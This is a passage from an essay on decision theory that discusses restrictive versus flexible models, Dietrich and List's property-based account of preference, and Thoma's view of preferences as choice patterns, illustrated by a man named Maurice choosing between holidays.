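Fudenberg, Gao and Liang suggest that one reason to prefer restrictive theories is that a flexible theory may fit details of one situation that don't carry over to the next. Evidence about attitudes to risk supports this. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compares economic models with two machine-learning methods on new sets of data, and finds that the economic models carry over more reliably. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) adds that the machine-learning methods do better within a single set of data, and that the economic model does better only when the new gambles differ from the old ones. An interpreter who has seen three of Maurice's choices and wants to predict a fourth also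 has to predict a choice between gambles that differ from the old ones.

### Explaining preferences by properties

To predict what Maurice will do with a new option, we need something that the new option shares with the old ones. In "Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence" (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List start from the properties of options. On their account, each option has certain properties in each context, and only some properties matter to the person there. The person ranks sets of properties, and this ranking determines their preferences among options. Write $P(x, K)$ for the properties that option *x* has in context *K*, and $M(K)$ for the properties that matter to the person in *K*. Then the person finds *x* at least as good as *y* in *K* exactly when

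$$P(x,K) \cap M(K) \;\geq\; P(y,K) \cap M(K)$$

where $\cap$ picks out what two sets have in common and $\geq$ is the ranking of sets of properties. Pettit's rule for splitting outcomes uses properties too, but here they also generate the preferences.

Suppose that three properties matter to Maurice. Rome is boring, mountaineering is frightening, and staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone to the mountains. His choices then show that he likes an option with none of these properties best, and would rather be bored than frightened and frightened than cowardly. We can now predict his choice about a holiday he has never considered. If a friend invites him caving, which also frightens him, he will choose it over staying at home but not over Rome. We couldn't predict this from the 90 orderings of menu-tied outcomes, because none of them ranks caving.

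Dietrich and List allow context to affect choice in two ways. In the version just given, the same properties always matter to Maurice, but staying at home has one of them only in some contexts. In the other version, what matters to him changes with the context. He may care about courage when choosing between an adventure and staying at home, for example, but not when Rome is an option. Both versions fit his first three choices. The first predicts that he will go to Rome when all three holidays are available, while the second makes no prediction until we know what matters to him in that context.

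This freedom means that properties alone don't explain Maurice's choices. If "being the option he takes when the alternative is home" counts as a property, or if what matters to him can change arbitrarily from one menu to the next, the account fits any choices and we are back with the 90 orderings. It explains something only if the interpreter uses a short list of properties that turn up in many situations and applies them consistently. Someone who says that Maurice would be a coward to refuse the mountains for his sofa, but not to refuse them for Rome, should be able to say why. Perhaps a trip to Rome gives him a respectable excuse. If so, we should expect him to stay at home happily when he has another such excuse, like a broken leg.

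### Does a preference cause a choice?

Thoma also thinks that explanations get their force from simple attitudes that apply in many situations. In her example, her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, although both drinks are in the kitchen on both days. He explains that she prefers the taste of coffee, but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. To fit both choices into decision theory, he has to describe the outcomes in much more detail, mentioning caffeine, meetings and how much tea is left. These detailed preferences help him only because he can see from them that she drank tea when she had a meeting, and infer that she wanted to stay calm.

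She illustrates this with a child who swaps one picture card for another. If we ask why and the child answers "because I preferred it", we learn almost nothing, since we still don't know whether the new card is prettier, completes a set or wins a game. Listing every feature of the card doesn't help, because we can't tell whether the child chose it *because of* a given feature or *in spite of* it.

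For example, "He preferred mountaineering to staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering" is true of Maurice's trip to the mountains, but it leaves out that the mountains frighten him and that he went anyway because he didn't want to be a coward. We can learn this from his choices only if fear and cowardice turn up in several of them. If the interpreter ties every outcome to its menu of available options and treats each as a separate item, his choices form no pattern from which to infer his reasons.

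Thoma and her opponents could agree so far, but they disagree about whether the detailed preferences are themselves mental states. Daniel Hausman takes a preference to be a comparison of two options that takes everything relevant into account, and Richard Bradley and James Joyce hold similar views. On this account, Maurice weighs his fear against his pride and reaches an overall judgment, which causes him to pack his boots. Its supporters argue, much as Bermúdez did, that a mere record of his choices couldn't explain them. Thoma places Dietrich and List on the same side, but they count preferences as mental states because preferences play the part of desires in explaining what people do.

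Thoma replies that many choices involve no such judgment. Someone who makes coffee while half asleep wants coffee, and may never have compared drinking it on a morning with no meeting and plenty of milk with every alternative. She cites psychological theories on which people respond directly to a feeling, or consider one feature after another until something tips the balance. Her opponents might say that people's choices wouldn't be so consistent unless they weighed everything up. She answers that people could also become consistent by learning from experience, or through evolution. If we read preferences as patterns of choice, decision theory applies to all these people, and even to rats and pigeons, without any claim about how they decide. (She does require the interpreter to describe the options as the person sees them, so staying at home is cowardly in the model only if Maurice thinks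 it is.)

This seems right about the half-asleep coffee drinker. It may be wrong about Maurice, who seems to deliberate at length about his holidays. But an interpreter can explain his trip by fear and pride without deciding whether he also formed an overall judgment, so Thoma's reading explains the trip equally well with fewer assumptions.

Her reading is less convincing when people act against their preferences. She argues that we can infer someone's desires from choices as safely as from mental preferences, since the two differ only when the person doesn't do what they prefer, and in that case the preference wouldn't explain the choice anyway. Suppose Maurice has a few drinks, books a week in the mountains when he could have had Rome, and is horrified the next morning. His preference for Rome doesn't explain the booking. But an interpreter who adds the booking to the pattern will wrongly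 conclude that mountains don't frighten him much, and will mispredict his next holiday. To leave the booking out, the interpreter needs evidence besides the choice itself, such as Maurice's reaction when the tickets arrive.
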